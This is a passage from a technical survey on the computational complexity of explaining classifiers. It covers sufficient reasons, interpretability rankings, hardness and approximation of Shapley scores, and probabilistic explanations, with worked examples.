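Audemard and colleagues use one construction to prove that finding even one minimal sufficient reason is NP-hard for lists, forests and networks. They add an extra feature to a formula and make the model output 0 when all features are 1, regardless of the formula's value. If the formula cannot be true, the output is always 0, and the only minimal sufficient reason for the all-one input is the empty set. If the formula can be true, the empty set is not sufficient. An algorithm that returns any minimal sufficient reason would therefore determine whether the formula can be true.

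The Σ2p result for smallest sufficient reasons comes from formulas made of alternatives joined by "or". Such a formula is a decision list with one rule per alternative and a default output of 0. Bassan and colleagues proved the problem Σ2p-hard for these formulas and reported a technical gap in earlier proofs.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives a new input the majority label of the k closest ones. Barceló and colleagues object to the common view that showing these neighbours is enough to explain a decision, because a neighbour with hundreds or thousands of features may itself be hard to understand. In one of their examples, a classifier with k = 1 labelled an image as the digit 4, and the smallest change that made it a 9 altered 13 of the 784 pixels. Those 13 pixels explain the decision better than a second complete image does.

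With k = 1 and 0/1 features, checking whether a set is sufficient is easy. If the decision is 1, the check takes each stored example labelled 0, copies its values into the open features and runs the classifier. The set is sufficient if the output is always 1. If some other way of filling the open features gives 0, the check will also find a 0, because the stored example nearest to that input is labelled 0. Changing an open feature to match this example brings the input one step closer to it and at most one step closer to any other, so it remains the nearest. With 1,000 stored examples, the check takes at most 1,000 runs.

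With k = 3, a counterexample needs at least two examples with the other label among its three nearest neighbours. It can't match both where they differ, and there may be exponentially many ways to combine them. Barceló and colleagues proved that checking a set is then coNP-complete, and that finding a smallest sufficient reason moves from NP to Σ2p.

Their proof for real-valued features shows how a compromise can encode a hard problem. It uses Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences on all features. Like the proof that compiling is hard, it starts from the problem of splitting numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 3, 1 and 2, the stored examples are as follows.

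| Stored example | Label | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (6, 2, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 1, 2) | 0 | 2 |

With k = 3, an input gets label 1 only if the first two examples are both at least as close to it as the third, with ties going to label 1. The input (6, 0, 0) qualifies because it is at distance 6 from all three. Its first coordinate comes from one example and its last two from another, which corresponds to the split 3 = 1 + 2. The numbers 3, 1 and 1 have no equal split, so the same construction gives every input label 0. The empty set is therefore sufficient for an input with label 0 exactly when no equal split exists. The proof for 0/1 features uses vertex cover instead, but also relies on two stored examples that differ on most features.

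The choice of distance affects the complexity as much as k, the number of neighbors that vote. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the inputs closer to one example than to another lie on one side of a flat boundary. The inputs with a given label therefore form a union of flat-sided regions, and linear programming can check each region. For any fixed k, this gives polynomial-time algorithms for checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason and for finding the nearest input with a different label. But the number of regions grows exponentially with k, and Barceló and colleagues give strong evidence that any algorithm for finding the nearest such input has a running time whose exponent grows with k. Finding a smallest sufficient reason remains NP-hard with either distance.

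For k = 1, Barceló and colleagues used solvers on the hard problems and computed explanations in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples.

### How many models, and how large

A random forest takes a majority vote among decision trees, and it can represent any formula made of alternatives joined by "or". The four-feature network computes such a formula, with three alternatives. An equivalent forest has one small tree for each alternative and two trees that always vote 1. It outputs 1 when at least three of its five trees vote 1, which happens exactly when at least one alternative holds. For m alternatives, the same construction uses m − 1 constant trees.

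In 2021, Izza and Marques-Silva used a translation of this kind to show that recognizing a minimal sufficient reason for a random forest is D^P-complete. The class D^P consists of problems that combine an NP question with a coNP question. Here, the proposed set must be sufficient, which is a coNP question, and minimal, which is an NP question.

The trees in such a translation can be tiny, because checking is hard even when each alternative has only three conditions. Bassan and colleagues proved that all the questions they studied stay just as hard when every model in the ensemble has constant size, whether the models are trees, linear classifiers or networks. Making the individual models smaller therefore doesn't help in the worst case if there can be many of them.

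Reducing the number of trees does help. If each of k trees has at most m leaves, there are at most m^k ways to pick one leaf from each tree. Each combination determines all the votes, and it is easy to check whether any input reaches all those leaves while agreeing with the fixed features. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, while a hundred trees with three leaves each give about 5 × 10^47, although the total number of leaves is the same. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones.

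Parameterized complexity makes such distinctions precise by treating one part of the input, the parameter k, separately from the overall size. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in a running time where k affects only a multiplying factor. For example, finding a vertex cover of at most k nodes takes time about 2^k times the size of the graph, so it is fast on huge graphs if k is small. The clique problem, which is to find k nodes that are all connected to one another, probably isn't fixed-parameter tractable. It is complete for a class called W[1], and researchers believe that for such problems k must affect the exponent, as it does in m^k.

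The next table takes the number of models in the ensemble as the parameter.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | complete for coW[1], the counterpart of W[1] for no answers | coNP-complete with two models |
| Is there a change this small? | W[1]-hard and in the larger class W[P]; exact class open | NP-complete with two models |
| Is there a sufficient reason this small? | NP-hard with one tree; in NP for any fixed number | Σ2p-complete with five models |
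| How many completions get output 1? | complete for #W[1], the counting version of W[1] | #P-complete with one model |

For trees, the first, second and fourth questions take polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed. If the number of leaves per tree is also fixed, they become fixed-parameter tractable, even with very many features. Bassan and colleagues credit several of these results to Ordyniak and colleagues, who proved in 2024 that the first two questions are hard for trees that vote by simple majority. Ordyniak and colleagues also showed that finding a minimal sufficient reason takes polynomial time for any fixed number of trees.

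For smallest sufficient reasons, the proof uses hitting-set duality. With a fixed number of trees, an algorithm can list all contrastive explanations in polynomial time. Finding a smallest set that contains at least one feature from each is then an NP problem.

Linear classifiers behave very differently. Explaining one is easy, but checking an explanation for two combined is already coNP-complete. If both must vote 1, the pair can accept only inputs with an exact total. A linear classifier paired with a linear detector of realistic inputs can do the same.

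However, the intractability result for two linear models depends on large weights. With small whole-number weights, a decision diagram can track both running sums at once. For 50 features and weights between −10 and 10, the diagram needs at most about 12.6 million nodes, and checking a set or finding a smallest change is then easy. The result is therefore weaker evidence about models with rounded weights than it appears.

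Combining networks, by contrast, does not raise the complexity class of explaining them, because one can merge several networks and their vote into a single network in polynomial time.

Worst-case counts of leaf combinations are also a poor guide to how solvers perform. The boosted trees from the 2019 checks of LIME and Anchors have about 10^45 combinations of leaves for even a single class, yet repairing an explanation took less than half a second on average for most of the datasets.

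### Cost as a definition of interpretability

Barceló and colleagues proposed using these differences to compare models. They call one model class strictly more "c-interpretable" than another for a given question (c stands for complexity) if answering the question for the first model class belongs to some complexity class, while answering it for the second is hard for a strictly larger complexity class. For example, linear classifiers are more c-interpretable than networks for finding the smallest sufficient reason, assuming that P differs from NP.

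All the questions in the 2020 paper are computationally easier for free decision diagrams, which include decision trees, than for neural networks. Linear classifiers are also easier than networks on every question except counting, which is #P-complete for both. These results agree with the common belief that trees and linear classifiers are more interpretable than networks. Neither trees nor linear classifiers are easier overall, since finding smallest sufficient reasons is easier for linear classifiers, counting is easier for trees, and finding the smallest change takes polynomial time for both.

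Audemard and colleagues made a similar proposal in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*. They measure the "computational intelligibility" of a class of models by which of nine questions about a model can be answered in polynomial time. The questions include finding a minimal sufficient reason, finding a closest input with a different decision, counting the inputs in a class, and checking whether an output ever falls when a feature rises. Decision trees have polynomial-time algorithms for all nine, but decision lists, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network have none unless P equals NP.

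The perfect score for trees depends on which questions are on the list. One of the nine asks for "minimum-cardinality explanations", meaning inputs that get the same decision with as few features set to 1 as possible, using only features that were 1 originally. Trees would have lost a point if the question had asked for the smallest sufficient reason instead.

### Six layers against thirty-six

Ordinary complexity classes can't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness proofs need only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore used parameterized complexity, with the number of changed features as the parameter, and a series of classes called the W(Maj) hierarchy. Level t, written W(Maj)[t], corresponds to circuits of depth t built from majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

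Their theorem shows that, for networks with 3t + 3 layers, finding a smallest change is hard for W(Maj)[t] and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7]. The problem therefore belongs to W(Maj)[10] for networks with six layers (t = 1) and is hard for W(Maj)[11] for networks with 36 layers (t = 11). If each level of the hierarchy is strictly larger than the one before, which is widely assumed but unproven, networks with 36 layers are harder to explain in this way than networks with six.

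The numbers are far apart because the two bounds are. The theorem does not separate six layers from seven, or even from 20, and the next pair it gives is nine layers and 45. It applies only to networks whose weights have a number of digits at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of neurons. The problem is hard even for six layers, since it is already hard for the first level. The result supports the view that depth can make explanation harder, but it concerns the worst case over all networks of a given depth, so a particular deep network may still be easier to explain than a particular shallow one.

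### Objections to the measure

A ranking of models by the computational complexity of explaining them changes with the question, as the comparison of trees with linear classifiers shows. It can also change with details that seem to have little to do with interpretability. For a classifier with three nearest neighbours, checking a set is coNP-complete with Manhattan distance but takes polynomial time with Euclidean distance, although a person looking at the same stored examples would hardly find the Euclidean version easier to understand. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of interpretability depends on the chosen questions. They say a more robust version would need to avoid relying on specific questions, and they leave this to future research.

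A more serious problem is that the time needed to compute an explanation is measured relative to the size of the model. By this measure, even a truth table is as interpretable as a linear classifier, because computing its explanations takes time polynomial in the length of the table, however long it is.

Decision trees can have the same problem. The earlier network with 40 features in 20 pairs outputs 1 if both features in at least one pair are 1. It needs only 20 hidden units, but any decision tree for the same function has more than a million leaves. The function outputs 0 on all 2^20 inputs with exactly one 0 in every pair, and each of these inputs needs its own leaf. Any two of them differ in at least one pair, where one has 0 and 1 and the other has 1 and 0. If both reached the same leaf, the tree would have tested neither feature of that pair on the way, and setting both features to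 1 would lead to the same leaf although the correct output is then 1.

Replacing this network with a tree would improve c-interpretability but make the model much harder to read. The definition compares how costs grow within each class of models. It does not account for how large a model of each class must be to do a given job, which someone choosing between a tree and a network also needs to know.

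Marques-Silva and Ignatiev raised another difficulty in *No Silver Bullet* (2023), arguing that even supposedly interpretable models need computed explanations because what a person reads off the model can contain unnecessary features. The decision diagram for the four-feature network is also a decision tree, since its branches merge only at the outputs. For the input 1011, its path tests all four features before it reaches output 0. The values of features 2 and 4 are enough to guarantee that output, so the other two tests are unnecessary.

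A path in a decision tree can contain arbitrarily more features than a sufficient reason needs. For example, a tree that checks whether at least one of 100 features is 1 can test the features in order and stop at the first 1. If only the last feature is 1, the path tests all 100 features, but the last one alone is a sufficient reason for the output.

This undermines the idea that no computation is needed, but it is consistent with the 2020 ranking because removing the unnecessary features from a path takes polynomial time. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva had earlier suggested a different criterion based on length. By their definition, a model is not interpretable if, for some input, its justification is arbitrarily larger than a minimal sufficient reason. Some decision trees and decision lists fail this test, whereas c-interpretability ranks trees near the top and lists at the bottom.

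None of these measures involves people. Barceló and colleagues note that most definitions of interpretability refer to human beings and are subjective. They do not claim to have found the right definition, and they describe their work as a study of how a formal notion correlates with common opinion. A linear classifier with 10,000 weights is fast to explain in their sense even if nobody can follow the explanation. No result in the table measures whether an explanation helps someone predict, correct or contest a decision.

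The authors add that their questions concern single decisions rather than a model's overall behaviour. They also caution that worst-case analysis can overstate how hard explanation is in practice. For example, decision lists have the same entries in the table as neural networks, yet Ignatiev and Marques-Silva could enumerate all the explanations for decision lists in practice. No comparable result exists for large networks.

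### Languages for asking questions

If a ranking of model classes depends on the chosen questions, one response is to study a whole language of questions. Arenas, Baez and colleagues proposed one, called FOIL, in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021). FOIL is a form of first-order logic, which uses "for all" and "there exists". Its variables stand for partial inputs, in which each feature is 0, 1 or blank.

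FOIL has two basic statements about a model. Pos(x) means that x has no blanks and gets output 1. The statement x ⊆ y means that y agrees with x wherever x is not blank. From these one can define Full(x), which means that x has no blanks, and then state that y is a sufficient reason for the decision on x:

Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∀z [ (y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z)) → (Pos(z) ↔ Pos(x)) ]

For x = 0011 in the four-feature network, the partial input with x2 = 0, x4 = 1 and the other two features blank satisfies this formula. A minimal sufficient reason is a y that satisfies the formula when no smaller part of y does. Users can combine such definitions into new questions without anyone designing a separate algorithm for each.

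This flexibility can make a FOIL question intractable to evaluate, even on a decision tree, because each "for all" or "there exists" may range over exponentially many partial inputs. Arenas and colleagues recover polynomial time by restricting either the models or the form of the questions. FOIL also compares partial inputs only by containment, which works for minimal sufficient reasons but gives no direct way to count features, and therefore to ask for a smallest sufficient reason. Work on such languages has continued, most recently with ExplAIner (2026).

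## The cost of exact Shapley scores, from 2021

A sufficient reason guarantees a decision, whereas a Shapley score measures how far a feature moves the average output. Computing one means adding up averages over many sets of fixed features. Let φ(S) be the expected output when the features in S keep their present values and the others vary at random. With n features, the score of feature i is

score(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S)]

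where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The factor in front is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

### The scores for the four-feature network

Take the input 0011 and let all 16 inputs be equally likely. The next table gives every term in the score of feature 2.

| S | φ(S) | φ(S ∪ {2}) | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
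| { } | 3/8 | 1/8 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1} | 1/8 | 0 | −1/8 | 1/12 |
| {3} | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| {4} | 3/8 | 0 | −3/8 | 1/12 |
| {1,3} | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| {1,4} | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| {3,4} | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/12 |
| {1,3,4} | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/4 |

The weighted differences add up to −1/3. The two middle columns contain φ for all 16 sets of features, so they are also enough to compute the other three scores. Grouping the terms by the number of features already fixed gives the following.

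| Feature | None fixed | One fixed | Two fixed | Three fixed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1/16 | −1/24 | −1/48 | 0 | −1/8 |
| 2 | −1/16 | −1/16 | −1/12 | −1/8 | −1/3 |
| 3 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/48 | 0 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 4 scores zero because its effects cancel. Fixing it after feature 1 raises the average output by 1/8, and fixing it after feature 2 lowers the average by 1/8. Whether such a score measures importance well is a separate dispute.

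The scores add up to −3/8, which is the decision, 0, minus the average output, 3/8. Shapley scores always add up to this difference, because in any order the successive changes lead from the average output to the decision.

For 30 features, the formula has more than 500 million terms per feature, and each term needs two averages.

### Scores are as hard as expected outputs

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, when features are independent, computing exact Shapley scores is as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to a polynomial factor.

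A fast method for computing Shapley scores would also quickly count the accepted inputs, those with output 1, because the expected output equals the decision minus the sum of the scores. In the example, this is 0 − (−3/8) = 3/8. Multiplying by 16, the number of possible inputs, gives six accepted inputs.

The other direction computes a score from a few expected outputs. When x2 is free, φ is an average over the cases x2 = 0 and x2 = 1, and when x2 is fixed, only the case x2 = 0 remains. The score therefore depends only on the two functions of x1, x3 and x4 that result from setting x2 to 0 and to 1. Because the weights depend only on the size of S, each function requires only four totals, T0 to T3, where Tk is the sum of the function's average outputs for every set of k fixed features.

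To find the totals, choose a number z and fix each of the three features at its present value with probability z/(1+z), drawing it at random otherwise. A particular set of k features is then the fixed set with probability z^k/(1+z)^3, so the expected output E satisfies

(1+z)^3 × E = T0 + T1 z + T2 z² + T3 z³

But this procedure is equivalent to drawing each feature independently, with probability (1/2 + z)/(1 + z) that it has its present value, so a method for computing expected outputs can find E directly. Four values of z give four equations for the four totals.

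With x2 at 0, the network outputs 1 only if x1 and x4 differ from their present values and x3 doesn't.

| z | Probability of the present value | E | (1+z)^3 × E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 3/64 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 5/216 | 5/8 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 7/512 | 7/8 |

The last column rises by 1/4 each time, so T0 is 1/8, T1 is 1/4, and T2 and T3 are zero. With x2 at 1, the same method gives 5/8, 7/4, 2 and 1. Subtracting the second list from the first, weighting the differences by 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, adding them and halving the sum gives −1/3 again. The halving accounts for x2 already having its present value half the time. For n features, the method computes 2n expected outputs per score and solves two small systems of equations.

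### Which models have easy scores

Shapley scores take polynomial time to compute for decision trees and linear regression, because expected outputs are easy to compute for both. In a decision tree, every input follows exactly one path, so adding up the probabilities of the paths gives the expected output. In linear regression, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

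Logistic regression looks almost as simple, since it only passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped function to get a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing its Shapley scores is #P-hard, even if all inputs are equally likely. They showed that the scores could be used to count the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, the same idea used to prove that compiling naive Bayes classifiers is hard. With very large weights, the S-shaped function acts almost like a threshold, so the average output is close to the share of selections from the list that add up to more than half the total. For the numbers 3, 1 and 2, this share is 3/8. It would be 1/2 if there were no equal splits, and the shortfall of 1/8 is half the fraction of selections that add up to exactly 3, which are {3} and {1,2} out of eight.

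Shapley scores are also hard to compute for a linear classifier with a 0/1 output, because they can be used to calculate how many inputs it accepts, and Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that this counting problem is #P-complete. Yet sorting the classifier's features by importance finds a smallest sufficient reason in polynomial time. For decision trees, the scores are easy to compute but a smallest sufficient reason is hard to find, so neither kind of explanation is easier to compute for every model.

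| Model with a 0/1 output | Shapley scores, independent features | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | #P-hard | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Free decision diagram | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Random forest with majority vote | #P-hard | Σ2p-hard |
| Neural network | #P-hard | Σ2p-hard |

For linear classifiers with small whole-number weights, counting is easy, so the theorem makes the scores easy as well.

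The difficulty of explaining the same trees also depends on which of the forest's outputs one explains. If the output is the average of the trees' outputs, such as the share of votes, its expected value is the average of their expected values, so computing the scores takes polynomial time. If the output is the final decision by majority vote, the forest can represent any formula made of alternatives joined by "or", and computing the scores is #P-hard.

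### A direct algorithm for compiled circuits

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues found a more direct method for deterministic decomposable circuits in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021). They first proved the result for uniform inputs in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020). The later paper allows any independent features, including those with more than two values.

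The algorithm computes the totals T0, T1 and so on for every gate, starting from the inputs:

- For a feature that is 1 with probability p, T0 is p and T1 is its present value.
- At a NOT gate above m features, each Tk becomes the number of sets of k features minus Tk.
- At an OR gate whose parts use the same features, the totals of the parts add up.
- At an AND gate, the new Tk is the sum of all products of a total Ti from one part and a total Tj from the other with i + j = k.

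When x2 is 0, the four-feature network reduces to "x1 and x3 and not x4". The lists (T0, T1) for x1, x3 and "not x4" are (1/2, 0), (1/2, 1) and (1/2, 0). Combining the first two gives (1/4, 1/2, 0), and combining that result with the third gives (1/8, 1/4, 0, 0). These match the totals found above with equations.

The OR rule needs determinism because it would otherwise count some inputs twice, and the AND rule needs decomposability because expected values multiply only if the parts are independent. If the parts of an OR gate use different features, a small correction accounts for the features missing from each part. Computing one score takes time proportional to the size of the circuit times the square of the number of features, not counting the extra time for arithmetic on long numbers.

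Neither decomposability nor determinism is enough by itself. Any circuit can be rewritten without AND gates, which makes it trivially decomposable, or without OR gates, which makes it trivially deterministic. Computing scores for circuits with only one of these properties is therefore as hard as for circuits in general. Arenas and colleagues report that Bertossi and León used the algorithm on binarized networks in 2023 after compiling them into suitable circuits, which is then the difficult step.

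### Relative and additive error

An approximate score might be good enough, depending on how one measures the error. A relative guarantee requires the estimate to be within a percentage of the true score, such as 10%, while an additive guarantee requires it to be within a fixed amount, such as 0.01.

Relative guarantees fail even for formulas made of alternatives joined by "or". Arenas and colleagues show this by adding a new feature y to such a formula as one more alternative and explaining an input in which y is 1. Fixing y at 1 makes the output 1. If the original formula is always true, the output was 1 anyway, so the score of y is zero. Otherwise the score is positive. An estimate within 10% of the score is zero only when the score is zero, so it would show whether the original formula is always true, which is a coNP-complete question. They conclude that no fast randomized algorithm can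 guarantee an error below any fixed percentage of the score unless NP equals RP, which would mean that such algorithms could solve every NP problem.

This is surprising because fast randomized algorithms can approximate the number of inputs that such a formula accepts to within any chosen percentage. But the equivalence between scores and expected outputs holds only for exact values, because a score is a sum of differences, and the difference between two averages can be badly wrong even when each average is accurate to within 1%.

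The result still holds if the formula has no negations and at most two features in each alternative. Only trivial formulas of this kind are always true, so the proof uses cliques instead, which are groups of mutually connected nodes in a graph. The formula has one alternative for every pair of unconnected nodes, so it is false exactly when the chosen nodes form a clique. The score of y is then a weighted count of cliques. Replacing every node with many connected copies makes the largest cliques dominate this count. Even a rough estimate would then be enough to tell whether the graph has a clique of m nodes or none larger than m/3, which is NP-hard to decide.

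Arenas and colleagues also proved that, under widely believed assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell which of two features has the lower score, even for formulas without negations. Ranking features is therefore hard too, even if their exact scores aren't needed. These limits also apply to neural networks, because networks can compute the same functions as these formulas.

Sampling does give an additive guarantee. The method draws a random order of the features and a random input, then switches that input's features one by one, in that order, to their values in the input being explained. The change in the output when a feature is switched is one sample of that feature's score. Each sample lies between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the average of about 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² samples is within ε of the true score with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of 0.01 and 95%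 confidence, this is about 74,000 samples, regardless of the number of features or the complexity of the network.

Estimating the scores of all 784 pixels of a digit image to within 0.01 at once, with the same confidence, takes about 207,000 orders and 160 million runs of the network. The scores add up to at most 1 in absolute value, so if they all have the same sign, their average size is at most about 0.0013. An error of 0.01 could then hide most of them, and reducing the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples. Some scores are far too small for sampling to detect. For example, if a formula with 100 features is false only when every feature differs from the input, the score of y is about 4 × 10^−33.

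### Dependent features

All these results assume independent features, but features in real data are rarely independent. When features depend on one another, φ(S) is the expected output over inputs that agree with the input being explained on S, and fixing one feature changes the likely values of others.

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that the scores can then be hard to compute even for a model that just returns one of its features. In their example, the data follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which the other features are independent once the class is known, and the model returns the class. Given the features in S, the probability of the class is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum. Averaging over all sets S is therefore hard for the same reason as in logistic regression, and deciding whether the score exceeds a given number is NP-hard.

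Computing the scores is also #P-hard when the distribution is a plain list of past cases, again even for a model that just returns the value of one feature. The rows that match the input on a set S of features can be different for every S, and there are exponentially many sets. The expected output of any model that is quick to run, however, takes only one pass through the list. The equivalence between computing the scores and computing expected outputs therefore fails when the features aren't independent.

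This result affects TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues presented in 2020 as an exact polynomial-time algorithm for decision trees. In a six-row example from Van den Broeck and colleagues, two features take the values 00 and 11 twice each, and 01 and 10 once each. Two of the three rows with x2 = 0 have x1 = 0, so x1 = 0 should have weight 2/3 when x2 = 0. TreeSHAP gives it weight 1/2, the share of all six rows that have x1 = 0. No correction can make TreeSHAP both exact and polynomial-time unless #P problems can be solved in polynomial time.

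*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) gives polynomial-time algorithms for computing SHAP scores under one kind of dependence, in which the features form a chain and each depends directly only on the one before. The algorithms cover decision trees, formulas whose alternatives never hold at the same time, and weighted automata, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and compute a number. A chain is easier than naive Bayes because fixing a feature's value makes the features before it independent of those after it, so an algorithm can work along the chain and keep track of only the last fixed feature.

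Another option is to change the definition of the score. Many tools fill the open features with values from a random data row, whether or not that row agrees with the fixed features. If a model returns the value of one feature, that feature's score is then its value minus its average. However, this can mean running the model on unrealistic combinations of values. When features are independent, both definitions give the same scores, so the change doesn't make the scores easy to compute for networks in general. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, by Marzouk and colleagues (2025), is a theoretical study of the complexity of several such versions.

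### Exact scores for networks since 2025

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk and Bassan, 2025) gives a general method for computing exact Shapley scores for tensor networks, which are models built from connected tables of numbers. For tensor trains, in which the tables form a chain, many processors in parallel can compute the scores in time that grows only with a power of the logarithm of the model's size. This works because the processors can combine neighbouring tables in pairs, halving their number each round, so 1,000 tables take about ten rounds.

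For binarized networks, they found that the scores take polynomial time to compute if the width (the number of neurons per layer) is fixed, but remain hard if only the depth is fixed. Fixing the width helps because a program can read the inputs one at a time and keep a running sum for each neuron in the first layer, and these sums determine the values in all later layers. With 784 inputs and three neurons per layer, there are at most about 480 million combinations of sums. With ten neurons, the bound is about 9 × 10^28, so the result is useful only for very narrow networks.

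*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts the methods of neural network verifiers. It fills open features with values from data rows, regardless of the values of the fixed features. The algorithm groups the sets S by whether they contain certain features, and computes a lower and an upper bound on the feature's effect within each group. The weighted sums of these bounds enclose the true score. If the bounds are too far apart, the algorithm splits a group in two and repeats the calculation.

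In the four-feature network, the effect of feature 2 ranges from −1/2 to −1/8 over all sets, so its score must lie in that range. Splitting the sets by whether they contain feature 4 gives two groups, each with weight 1/2. The effect lies between −1/2 and −1/4 in the group with feature 4, and between −1/4 and −1/8 in the other. The score is therefore between −3/8 and −3/16, which is enough to prove that feature 2 has a lower score than feature 1. A real run may need more splits, because a verifier's bounds are usually looser than these.

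The algorithm needs no splits for a linear function. On a ReLU network, it can stop early if a few splits leave groups in which the feature's effect is nearly linear. In the worst case it must still examine every set, as the hardness theorem suggests. Boetius and colleagues report that it handles search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods did. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, so a search space a thousand times larger means only about ten more features. They also use the exact scores to test sampling methods, which researchers could previously check only on very small networks or simpler models.

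## Explanations that hold with high probability, from 2021

Unlike Shapley scores, strict sufficient reasons guarantee a decision, but they are often too long to be useful. In the 2018 experiments on small networks, minimal sufficient reasons contained about 60% of the features. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological studies in which people could hold about seven items in short-term memory and reason about only four or five interacting items.

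One remedy is to let an explanation fail on a small share of inputs. In an example from Koriche and colleagues, guaranteeing that a bank approves a loan takes six conditions on the applicant's finances and background. The bank approves 98% of applicants who meet just the conditions on income and debt ratio, whether or not they meet the others.

### A guarantee with exceptions

A set S is a δ-sufficient reason for the decision on x if

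Pr_z [ f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) ] ≥ δ

where each open feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Setting δ to 1 gives back the strict definition. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, called such sets δ-relevant. Bassan and colleagues use a more general definition in which the open features can follow any distribution.

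Allowing rare exceptions can make an explanation much shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a linear classifier with 1,000 features. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the output is 1 if the total is at least 1,250. When every feature is 1, a strict sufficient reason needs 251 features: the first and any 250 others. But if only the first is fixed and the rest are set at random, about 500 of the others will be 1, far more than the 250 needed, so feature 1 alone is a 0.999999-sufficient reason.

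This probability depends on the assumption that the features are independent. If the other 999 features were symptoms of one disease, they might often all be 0, and feature 1 alone would then often not be enough to keep the decision.

### Fixing more can make a decision less certain

Adding features to a strict sufficient reason leaves it sufficient, but this can fail when exceptions are allowed, as it does for the four-feature network on the input 0011.

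| Features fixed | Completions | Completions with output 1 | Probability of keeping the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 6 | 5/8 |
| {1} | 8 | 1 | 7/8 |
| {1,3} | 4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| {1,3,4} | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| all four | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After feature 1 is fixed, the only counterexample left is 0111. It agrees with 0011 on features 3 and 4, so fixing each of them halves the number of completions but keeps the counterexample. With all three features fixed, half of the remaining completions are counterexamples, a larger share than when no features are fixed.

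The deletion procedure relies on never having to retest a feature it has kept. With δ = 5/8 and the order 1, 2, 3, 4, it drops feature 1, keeps feature 2 because {3,4} has probability 1/2, and then drops features 3 and 4. It returns {2}, but the empty set already has probability 5/8, so {2} is not minimal.

Retesting feature 2 at the end would correct this answer, but retesting isn't always enough. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three features, where the output is 0 if exactly two features are 1, and 1 otherwise. For the input 111, removing any one feature lowers the probability from 1 to 1/2, while removing all three gives 5/8. With δ = 5/8, a procedure that tests only single removals would stop at once and return all three features.

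*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a definition that avoids this problem. It limits the probability that a random input both agrees with x on S and gets a different decision. Fixing another feature cannot raise this probability, so the deletion procedure works again. The procedure takes polynomial time on decision trees and on compiled circuits that allow fast counting.

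However, a set of features can satisfy this limit just by being large enough, even if the features are irrelevant. With 0/1 features, a random input agrees with x on any given seven features with probability 1/128, so every set of seven features satisfies a limit of 0.01.

### Counting makes the problem harder

Allowing exceptions makes explanations shorter but makes the smallest one harder to find in the worst case. A single counterexample is enough to refute a strict sufficient reason, whereas refuting a 0.9-sufficient reason requires showing that more than a tenth of its completions are counterexamples.

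This kind of question belongs to PP, a class of problems that compare a count with a threshold. A standard example is "Do more than half of the inputs get output 1?" PP is at least as hard as NP. If we add a feature t to a network that makes the output 1 when t is 1 and leaves it unchanged when t is 0, half of all inputs get output 1 because of t. More than half then get output 1 exactly when some input to the original network does.

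NP^PP is defined like Σ2p, the class for smallest strict reasons, but with a PP oracle in place of Σ2p's NP oracle. Here the PP oracle checks whether a guessed set of features is δ-sufficient. Since a PP oracle can also solve NP problems, NP^PP contains Σ2p. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a δ-sufficient reason with at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for every δ with 1/2 ≤ δ < 1. Their theorem is about Boolean formulas, which neural networks can simulate.

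The proof starts from E-MAJ-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the first k variables of a formula can be set so that more than half of the settings of the remaining variables make the formula true. An explanation can only fix values already in the input, so the proof gives each of the k variables a twin. The original is 0 in the input and the twin is 1, so fixing the original represents choosing 0, and fixing the twin represents choosing 1.

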